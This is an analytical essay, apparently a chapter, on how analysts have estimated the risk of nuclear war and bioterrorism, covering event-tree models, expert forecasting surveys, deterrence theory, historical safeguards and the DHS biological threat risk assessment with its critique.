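A scenario model breaks a war into steps, as an event tree does for a reactor accident. In 2008 Hellman modelled a full-scale war between the United States and Russia that grew out of a Cuba-like crisis. Some event starts a confrontation, the confrontation becomes a major crisis, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting becomes a full-scale nuclear war. Hellman took the first two numbers from history, which offered three starting events in about 50 years, one of which became a major crisis. History had no examples of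 the last two steps, so Hellman gave each a range from 10% to 50%:

- Low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% per year
- High: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% per year

The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two steps that have never happened. Hellman called the result a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. In the later work, Hellman made the scenario less detailed by merging the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer numbers leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

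Baum and colleagues tried to cover all the routes. They started with a question about the first state to fire: does it believe that it is already under nuclear attack? If not, it is starting a nuclear war on purpose, and the model gives six scenarios for this. A direct war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war comes first, and each can escalate deliberately or against the leaders' wishes. If the state does believe that it is under attack, it is mistaken, and the model gives eight scenarios. In four of them a nuclear weapon has really exploded, but not as an act of war: it may have gone off by accident at home or abroad, been set off without authority, or belonged to terrorists who built it. In the other four the alarm is false. The cause may be a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, a human error, or a technical fault. The yearly rate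 of nuclear war is then:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(strike | threat) + λ(false belief) × P(strike | false belief)

Each λ is the number of such events expected per year, and each P is the conditional probability that one of them leads to a nuclear strike. Baum and colleagues declined to put numbers in their model because they thought this would take considerable guesswork and probably give a badly mistaken answer.

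The model is still useful without numbers, because different routes call for different precautions. In 1979 an American technician loaded a training tape of a nuclear attack into a live warning computer, an error that calls for better training and procedures. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a false alarm that a better chip would have prevented. Neither precaution would stop a conventional war from spreading to a submarine base.

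The US Congress asked for a study of these methods in the defence budget law for 2020. The result, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), came from the country's main scientific advisory body. Its committee sorted possible nuclear wars into seven scenario classes:

- preventive: a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger
- preemptive: a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon
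- escalatory: a smaller conflict grows
- catalytic: a third party draws nuclear powers into war
- accidental
- unauthorized
- misinformed: leaders act on false information

The committee said these classes overlap and are not exhaustive. It warned analysts to include every class they can think of, because leaving any out makes the risk look smaller. It thought it possible, "and perhaps even likely", that a future nuclear war would start for reasons that current analyses had completely overlooked.

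The committee's second volume, also titled *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), seems to conflict with this. It says that a reliable analysis must include a realistic and "in principle complete" description of how the present could lead to the feared outcome. Analysts can meet this standard if they use broad enough classes of scenario. Baum and colleagues first ask whether a state believes it is under nuclear attack, which covers nearly every case. Their finer divisions may leave gaps. For example, a surprise attack with no war or crisis beforehand has no obvious place among the 14 scenarios. Broad classes are more complete but harder to estimate, because an analyst has less evidence about "deliberate nuclear war" in general than about false alarms from faulty chips. The committee also warned against too much detail, since each added detail makes a scenario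 less likely.

The National Academies committee said that an estimate of the total risk of nuclear war "may have little or no policy relevance", because the uncertainties are so large and leaders may be unwilling or unable to take them into account. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how much a particular measure would reduce a particular risk. For example, keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may discourage a surprise attack, but it makes a mistaken launch more likely. A leader who knows only that the total risk is 1% per year can't tell whether to take the missiles off alert, because that depends on how much of the risk comes from a surprise attack and how much from a mistaken launch.

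Hellman would answer that even a crude estimate of the total risk can show whether countries can rely on nuclear deterrence indefinitely. They could if it failed once in 100 million years, but not if it fails once a century. This is a good reason to want an estimate to within a factor of ten, but not to trust any particular figure.

The committee found few official US efforts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception is a tool at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Analysts there assess the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary and update the assessment daily. Their commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary, and the president received briefings based on the assessment at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. The tool is qualitative, and its official scope excludes minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent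 launches. The United States takes nuclear war very seriously by any ordinary measure, and it has done so without a complete list of scenarios or an agreed probability.

### Asking experts for a number

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind, in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and the median member of the American public at 10%.

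Participants did not have to supply a scenario, but many had one in mind. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The survey also asked how particular events would change their answers. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one expert held all these views. The chance of catastrophe would be 10% with an invasion and about 3.3% without one:

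(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 3.3%) ≈ 5%

Half of this expert's 5% would come from futures in which China invades Taiwan. The expert can reach this answer without knowing how the invasion would start or who would fire first. Other events, including a North Korean nuclear test and the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, hardly changed the median participant's estimate.

The median expert also thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, that reviews of each state's safeguards against accidental use would cut it by 20%, and that six such policies together would halve it. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar notice for an article on the survey, adds that respondents thought less of two widely discussed ideas, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority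 to launch them.

Such forecasts are hard to check. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, which would happen four times out of five if that estimate was right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nuclear wars are too rare for anyone to have built a similar record of forecasting them. Another limitation of the 2024 survey is that most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, though it included a sizeable group of experts from South Asia.

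The estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates, although they describe somewhat different events:

| Source | Event | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Nuclear war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale US-Russian war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
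| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Carl Lundgren combined the risks from three routes to war and estimated a more than 50% chance of a nuclear war during the past 66 years, which implies a rate of about 1% per year or higher. This matches Hellman's figure, but both estimates draw on much the same period of history, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

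A precaution may be worthwhile anywhere in this range. Even at a 0.05% chance per year, an event that would kill at least 10 million people has an expected toll of at least 5,000 deaths a year. Whether the chance is 0.05% or 1% matters more when a precaution is very expensive or creates dangers of its own, as rapid disarmament might.

### Forecasting a particular crisis

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a spread of about seven orders of magnitude. They may have imagined different routes to an attack, so forecasters who all start from the same written account of a crisis might agree more closely.

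Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tested this in three workshops in 2024 and reported the results in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Thirty-six experts took part, among them nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. One workshop dealt with the United States and North Korea, one with the United States and Russia, and one with the United States and China. Each group received four one-page crisis scenarios set in 2029 and a description of each side's forces and policies.

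Every crisis began with 25 deaths. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear weapons in South Korea again. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise and misses. The allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers, and North Korea then strikes the air base that will hold the weapons, killing 13. The experts had to judge how far the crisis would climb through six thresholds:

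| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis |
| 1 | Another 100 deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Participants wrote down a conditional probability for each step up. They could also add jumps, such as a move straight from an alert to an attack on a US state. They discussed how each threshold might be crossed, but kept their numbers private so nobody would copy a confident colleague.

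Participants disagreed widely even when they considered the same scenarios. For one of the Chinese crises, their estimates of the chance of reaching threshold 5 differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for a nuclear attack on the United States would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The researchers had hoped to learn whether North Korean crises were more dangerous than Chinese or Russian ones, but the estimates varied too much to show any difference. Nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than the other participants.

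Some of this spread follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose two experts accept the same five steps. One gives each step a 0.3 chance once the earlier steps have happened, and the other gives each a 0.6 chance:

- 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%
- 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078, or 7.8%

The experts differ by a factor of two at each step and by a factor of 32 at the end. If the story had ten steps and they still differed by a factor of two at each, their final estimates would differ by a factor of 1,024. More detail helps only if it brings their estimates for individual steps closer together, or if each expert is higher on some steps and lower on others, so that the differences partly cancel.

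This arithmetic doesn't explain the most extreme answers. Two people would have to differ by an average factor of 10,000 at each of five steps to end up 20 orders of magnitude apart. The Carnegie Endowment researchers saw little meaning in the gap between two tiny probabilities, since both participants were in effect ruling the event out. They took the gap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion more seriously. Those estimates could come from giving each of five steps a 10% chance or a 1% chance, and skilled forecasters can usually tell a 10% event from a 1% event.

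Participants also disagreed about the route. There were 16 possible paths from the opening crisis to an attack on a US state. On average, a participant's estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that any such attack would come by the path they thought most likely. Yet in every crisis, participants were split among five to eight different paths as the most likely. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was almost certain that an all-out attack would come directly from the opening clash, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in order. Most had stressed in discussion how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied far more confidence. The design may have encouraged this, because it required an estimate for each single step but made estimates for jumps over thresholds optional.

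The participants also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after the first nuclear explosion. One expected the four North Korean crises to develop differently up to that point and identically afterwards, while another expected nearly the reverse. They agreed more about whether a nuclear war could be contained. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought the war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first use of nuclear weapons than to go on to American use, and least likely to reach an attack on a US state.

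The researchers attributed the spread in estimates to real disagreement about how wars escalate, not to forecasting as a method. That probably explains much of the spread, but they also reported that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities. A one-day workshop can't fully separate what a person believes about China from their trouble expressing a very small probability. The researchers also regretted using a different adversary each time, because this kept them from checking whether three groups would give similar answers to the same crises.

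To find where policy could help most, they calculated how much a 1% cut in the probability of each step would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. In a chain with no jumps, every step gives the same benefit. Once jumps are possible, the upper steps usually matter more, because more of the paths pass through them. The three workshops produced fairly similar rankings of the steps, although their participants disagreed enormously about the total risk. The greatest benefit came from preventing escalation after a nuclear weapon had been used. When the researchers asked for practical ways to do this, participants often had none, and most suggested measures they would probably have favoured before the exercise.

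Nuclear alerts were a more promising target. Participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, so a government that waits for heavy fighting before worrying about alerts may be too late. There have been real nuclear alerts to study, whereas nobody has seen one nuclear power respond to another's nuclear attack.

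Leaders already act on forecasts of this kind. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The warning apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to deter Moscow. The Russian troops withdrew that November without being encircled, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

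The Carnegie researchers recommend that intelligence agencies give leaders the range of individual estimates behind such a figure, and that leaders ask each adviser which path to nuclear use seems most likely. Two advisers may both say 10% when one fears a false alarm and the other fears a desperate general, and a hotline might prevent only the first kind of war.

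## Deterring a war whose course nobody can predict

The experts in the Carnegie workshops could not agree on how a crisis would turn into a nuclear war, but governments have relied on the fear of such a war for more than seventy years. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. During the Cold War the United States threatened the Soviet Union with "unacceptable consequences" if it attacked, which Scouras (2021) translates as nuclear devastation in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*. Both countries spread their weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that neither could be sure of destroying all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack.

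Such a threat is believable as a response to an attack on the homeland, but less so in a smaller dispute. A leader who says "leave that island or I will start a nuclear war" is threatening to destroy their own country too, and the other side may assume the leader is bluffing.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still threaten to raise the risk of one. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his later illustration of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, where either might slip, both are in danger, and the other may give in to end the danger. Another History News Network article describes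 this as using probability to divide a threat that seems indivisible.

Suppose that countries A and B both claim an island. Losing it would cost A 10 points and B 5, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 100. A can't credibly threaten a deliberate war, because it would lose 100 points to save 10. But it can send warships, which both sides think adds a 1% chance of war through a collision, a misread order or something that neither has thought of. They take turns, and each step is twice as risky as the one before:

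| Step | Added chance of war | Expected loss to the country that moves | Its loss if it gives up the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends warships | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| B sends warships | 2% | 2 | 5 |
| A puts its missiles on alert | 4% | 4 | 10 |
| B would have to go further | 8% | 8 | 5 |

B gives way at the fourth step. Even if it were certain that A would then back down, it would be risking 8 points to save 5. A wins because it cares more about the island, but by then the two countries have run a total risk of:

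1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96) = 0.069, or about 7%

If B had known from the start how much A cared, it would have given up the island at once. It sent its warships because it thought A might back down.

Neither country can describe the war it fears, but each needs only a rough idea of how much a step adds to the risk. A full description might even spoil the threat. If war could come only through a collision between two particular ships, B could move its ship away. A would then have to start the war on purpose, and B has no reason to believe it would. The Reagan administration also saw a use for uncertainty. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a presidential directive told the armed forces to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond to an attack, and not to rely irrevocably on launching missiles as soon as they had warning of one.

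This kind of threat is hard to control. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that a strategist should keep the threat as small as possible, because threats can fail and accidents can happen. If threats always worked, nobody would have to carry them out, and there would seem to be no limit to how large they should be. A strategist who misjudges the risk may go too far. If each step in the example were three times as dangerous as both countries thought, the total risk would be 20%. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the risk in the Cuban missile crisis differed by a factor of more than thirty. Dixit and colleagues' model of that crisis suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink.

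### Safeguards against a class of failures

Governments can take precautions against a war even if they can't foresee how it would start. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had published more than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. He particularly admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to force the United States into war with the Soviet Union. Bryant had probably invented the crucial details, but Schelling didn't think this mattered. The novel's last-minute bargaining between the two governments made readers think about what turns a mishap into a war.

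Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen or a deranged officer leads to full-scale war only if a leader decides to attack, and a leader would decide that quickly only out of fear that waiting would be worse. Most scenarios for accidental war include this decision, and a government can make all of those scenarios less likely by building forces that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. Its leaders can then wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Their opponents know this, so they are under less pressure to strike first. Schelling's example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times, which might cause more accidents but fewer accidental wars, because a surprise attack could not destroy those bombers on the ground.

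Launch procedures can also allow for false alarms. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, quote a 1962 newspaper report in which the head of the US Strategic Air Command said he had not alerted the president to an apparent warning because he suspected a fault in the warning system. Other rules require several people to agree before anyone can fire. On the Soviet submarine near Cuba, three senior officers had to consent before the crew could launch the nuclear torpedo, according to Scouras. Such a rule guards against one person's bad judgement, whatever its cause, so the people who wrote it did not have to foresee that American destroyers would drop practice depth charges on the submarine.

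Locks on nuclear weapons grew out of analysis. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé's 1958 study for the RAND Corporation, proposed fitting them to the weapons themselves. The United States was then placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy later halted deliveries of these weapons until plans for locks were under way. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one.

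In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four purposes that a lock might serve:

- stopping a psychotic individual from firing a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force

Wiesner asked what the available equipment could do, rather than designing the programme around any one of these. Most of the weapons would get a lock that kept them inoperable until someone entered a numerical code. This would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, whatever their motives. Thieves might find a way round the lock, so fully protecting a stolen weapon would require engineers to develop one that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. Wiesner therefore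 had to distinguish classes of misuse, but he did not need a story about a particular base or officer.

He offered five programmes, ranging from $2.9 million for the weapons most ready for quick use to about $23 million for all the weapons in Europe committed to NATO. Kennedy chose the widest in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The low price probably made it easier to act before anyone had misused a weapon.

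Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, though related proposals were older. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) notes an unsuccessful proposal for a direct link as early as 1958. *In Case of Emergency* recounts that during the crisis, processing a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took more than 12 hours, and by then a second message had arrived. Two months after the crisis, the United States proposed a link in a working paper on war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the first teletype machines began operating that August.

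The hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), provides for use "in time of emergency" but doesn't define the term. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement*, the American government had suggested a somewhat narrower use, in military crises that seemed to threaten either country directly and moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

People who ask for concrete scenarios could fairly cite this history, since one late message did more to persuade the two governments than four years of general argument. But the governments needed little detail. They had learned that their messages were too slow, and they did not need to know what the next crisis would be about.

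During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Miller writes, the leaders exchanged twenty messages over the hotline. President Johnson used it to reassure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria. In 1991 the strategist Desmond Ball pointed out that the hotline would not survive a large nuclear exchange, when the two leaders would need it to stop the war. A safeguard that covers many kinds of danger can still fail in an important case that people notice only when they work through a specific scenario.

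### What the absence of nuclear war since 1945 proves

By 1962 the public knew of 50 accidents and failures involving nuclear weapons, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. Goldstein and Miller described two schools of opinion, one reassured by the military's safety techniques and the other alarmed by the failures. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* (2015) notes that still no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, while Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

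The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that deterrence is stable, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win with bearable losses. Waltz argued that nobody can expect this of a war against a nuclear state, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. Leaders don't need to be wise or good at calculation to see this, so Waltz expected new nuclear states to be cautious too. Kennedy's behaviour in 1962 supports this argument. According to Scouras in *Reflections*, Kennedy held back from bombing the missile sites in Cuba because he feared that some missiles would survive and destroy at least one American city. According to *The Nuclear Seduction*, Cold War leaders did understand how devastating a war would be, but were sometimes willing to risk it.

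Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that nuclear weapons are in the hands of large organisations, which have their own routines and rivalries and reasons to hide mistakes. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American military records and found dangerous incidents that senior leaders had known little about. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, as the alarm did at Volk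 Field.

A follower of Waltz could say that the fighters stayed on the ground and no war began, while a follower of Sagan could say that a wiring mistake nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air and that next time the officer may be too late. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) similarly argues that the submarine incident near Cuba could support either Kennedy's high estimate of the risk or Bundy's low one, depending on how one interprets it. The count of peaceful years doesn't settle the dispute either, since it fits both a low yearly risk and a much higher one. It would help more to know how many safeguards were left in each incident, and whether one fault could have disabled them all.

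Schelling and Sagan may both be largely right. Deterrence could make a deliberate attack very unlikely while accidents and misunderstandings account for most of the remaining risk. Scouras thinks this was arguably true of the Cold War, although planners on both sides concentrated on a massive surprise attack. Schelling's theory requires Sagan to be partly right. If every government had perfect control of its forces, a step towards the brink would add no risk and so would frighten nobody. For the same reason, making nuclear weapons safer might tempt leaders to take more chances with them, but this is a weak reason not to fix a badly wired alarm.

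### How far the comparison with nuclear war reaches

Nobody knows what course a nuclear war would take, as people who say "we fear nuclear war without a script" rightly point out, but nuclear planners know a great deal else. The National Academies committee cited estimates of some 13,000 nuclear weapons in the world, about 90% of them American or Russian. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapons do to cities.

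Planners also have some idea of how a war could turn nuclear. In one of the committee's sketches, Russia invades the Baltic states and then uses a few nuclear weapons to make NATO negotiate. In another, the United States attacks China's conventional missiles during a war over Taiwan, and China mistakes this for an attack on its nuclear forces because some of its missiles and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. Each sketch identifies the countries, the weapons and a motive, but neither gives a step-by-step account.

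The safeguards depended on this knowledge. Wiesner could recommend locks because he knew which weapons needed them, and Kennedy knew whom he wanted to reach by hotline. Deterrence by retaliation also requires an opponent one can identify and hurt. None of these measures would be easy to use against an unknown attacker with a weapon that does not yet exist.

People also ask for more detail about nuclear war when a claim goes beyond what the bombings and tests have shown. Some people have expected extinction from worldwide fallout, the loss of the ozone layer, or nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Scouras accepts that a nuclear war could kill billions of people but, after examining each mechanism, finds "no credible scenario" in which no humans survive. This may be too confident, because Scouras elsewhere admits large gaps in what scientists know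 about the effects of fire and climate change after a nuclear war. Scouras also notes that they discovered the electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area, late in the testing programme and by accident.

When Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, nobody had built or tested one. They could not say which city would be bombed or how the decision would be made, but other physicists could check their account of the chain reaction. Roosevelt's government first set up a small committee, which approved $6,000 for experiments. The government committed to building a bomb only after further research, including a British study in 1941 that judged one feasible. A warning about an unfamiliar weapon can therefore deserve attention even if it doesn't describe how the weapon would come to be used, but it needs other support, such as a mechanism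 that experts can test. Without such support, comparing the threat to nuclear war may justify a modest study, but not spending on the scale of nuclear defence.

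## The US attempt to list every bioterrorist attack

Unlike nuclear planners, officials who plan against bioterrorism may know neither the weapon nor the attacker. Americans found this in 2001, when letters containing anthrax reached politicians and journalists. In April 2004 a presidential directive ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government choose which research and precautions to pay for. According to the National Academies, DHS finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and issued a classified report on it that October. DHS analysts tried to follow every route by which terrorists might use any of 28 biological agents, from the decision to attack to the number of deaths.

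### A tree with a billion paths

DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, which borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from reactor engineering. The list contained 27 natural agents and one engineered agent, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

Battelle's event tree divided an attack into 17 stages, which the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists. The first three were how often a group attacks, what kind of target it picks and which agent it uses. They had 4, 8 and 28 options, which makes 896 paths. Later stages covered how the group obtains, produces, transports and releases the agent, and whether the authorities intercept or detect the attack. By the last stage there were just over a billion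 paths. The full tree was too large to solve in one piece, so the analysts ran each agent separately and combined the results. Many paths stopped early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them. The smallest tree for a single agent had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

Battelle had no failure records like those for reactor parts, so it asked experts, most of them its own staff, for the probability of each branch and some indication of its uncertainty. A computer then generated 500 versions of each agent's tree, multiplied the probabilities along every path, and combined them with estimates of deaths. DHS divided each agent's result by the total for all 28, so that the average risks added up to 1, and ranked the agents.

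Even if terrorists had chosen a particular agent, a typical path had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths or more. A path that led to 20,000 deaths would add only 0.000002 deaths to that agent's expected toll, so the ranking depended on adding up many tiny numbers.

### An attacker who can change plans

At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, then part of the National Academies, reviewed the method and published *A Call for Change* in September 2008. The committee's main objection was that terrorists can change their plans in response to security. A terrorist who sees guards outside one building can go to another, whereas a pump in a reactor does not fail more often because engineers have strengthened the valve next to it. The committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not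 an input". If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, Battelle's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* uses the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 to show how attackers look for a weak point. The bombers checked in a bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. Nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London, because staff at each airport assumed that someone in Malta had already done so.

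A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a terrorist group will attack either building A, where 100 people would die, or building B, where 80 would. Experts give A a 0.7 chance of being the target and B a 0.3 chance:

(0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 80) = 94 expected deaths

The defender now protects A so well that an attack there would kill only 10 people. If the attacker cannot switch, the probabilities stay the same and the expected toll falls by two-thirds:

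(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 80) = 31 expected deaths

But a group that can switch, and wants to kill as many people as possible, will attack B and kill 80. The defender might have done better to spend the same money on both buildings. Suppose that this would halve the deaths at each, to 50 at A and 40 at B:

| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker keeps to 0.7 and 0.3 | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier target |
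|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 |
| Protect A only | 31 | 80 |
| Divide the money | 47 | 50 |

If the probabilities of attack are fixed, protecting A alone appears to save the most lives, 63. But it saves only 20 if the attacker can switch targets, while dividing the money saves 50.

DHS (2008) replied that the committee had misunderstood how it obtained the probabilities. It said that intelligence analysts had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, and that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed in a meeting that analysts could do this. This is a fair defence of the probabilities for the precautions that existed in 2006. But the government wanted to compare new precautions, and each could change the attacker's plans, so DHS would have had to ask the analysts again for every option.

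Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, applied the objection to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using DHS's method beforehand would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda targeting the World Trade Center and to it using airliners as weapons. Multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the committee's main one, because a sound analysis adds up the probabilities of all similar plots. Fixed probabilities are misleading because they don't change when airlines reinforce cockpit doors.

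### Precision without data

The committee found much of the calculation needlessly complicated. Experts had to supply a range for each probability, but only the average affected the forecast of deaths. An expert who couldn't decide whether a branch had a 0.2 or a 0.4 chance had the same effect on the forecast as one who was sure it was 0.3. Banks, a statistician on the committee, noted that the model took several days to run, which made it hard for officials to test a new assumption.

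The committee also found mathematical errors. One stage of the tree allowed for a group that attacks repeatedly until someone stops it. If each further attack has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the group should manage 10 attacks on average:

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The formula in DHS's report gave 1.25, and Battelle's later replacement gave 91. The committee thought even a correct formula would be of little use, because the first attack would change every other probability in the tree. DHS answered that only one of the alleged errors in its assessment was real, and that this error had not affected the results.

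DHS and the committee also disagreed about the disease models. To estimate the toll of a contagious agent, the analysts divided the population into groups such as exposed, infected and recovered, and calculated how people would move between them. One version had about 40 groups. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the data needed for such detail did not exist for any agent on the list, so the results looked far more precise than they were. DHS complained that the committee had reviewed a model proposed for the 2008 assessment. In 2006 DHS had used models of this type for only six of the 28 agents, with figures drawn from more than 2,800 articles. The committee may well have criticised the wrong version, but the number of articles doesn't show that anyone had measured the quantities the model needed.

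DHS also made the risks add up to 1, so the published figures showed only each agent's share of the total. The committee noted that if better detectors and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their former level, none of these figures would change. DHS replied that White House officials had asked for relative risks and found them useful. Relative risks can help someone divide a fixed budget between vaccines, but they can't show how large the budget should be. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly objected that the department's method didn't indicate how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

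Ranking agents one at a time can also hide a good precaution. Suppose the top agent accounts for 30% of the risk and five lower ones for 10% each. A fully effective vaccine against the top agent would remove 30% of the risk, while a cheap drug that was fully effective against the other five would remove 50%. Someone reading down the list would probably start with the vaccine. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

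### Modelling the attacker's choice

The committee proposed several ways to let the attacker respond. The simplest was to turn the event tree into a decision tree, in which the attacker chooses the branch with the greatest expected damage at each stage they control. The other stages, such as whether the police intercept the attack, are still left to chance. The right-hand column of the table shows the results for the two buildings.

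Another model included the defender's choices. The government first chooses its defences, *d*, which are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, *a*. The government then responds with measures, *m*, that its earlier spending has made possible, such as handing out a vaccine it has already stockpiled. If D is the damage before this response and R is the amount by which the response reduces it, the government is looking for:

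min over *d* of [ max over *a* of ( min over *m* of ( D(*d*, *a*) − R(*d*, *a*, *m*) ) ) ]

The aim is to choose the defences that leave the least harmful worst case. A third proposal used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Because nobody knows the damage figures exactly, analysts would draw many possible sets of figures, solve the game for each, and count how often each choice came out best. This would stop them from ignoring a threat almost as bad as the worst one.

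The committee also recommended red teams, in which people play the attackers. Red teams are a fairly cheap way for officials to find out what they have overlooked, but they can't show how to divide a budget.

DHS objected that the proposed models assumed terrorists were too clever. An attacker who always picks the deadliest option must know which option that is, and the US government could not always predict this even after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believed would happen, and DHS had even less evidence about that than about what terrorists did. DHS also consulted outside specialists, who thought that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at worst debatable.

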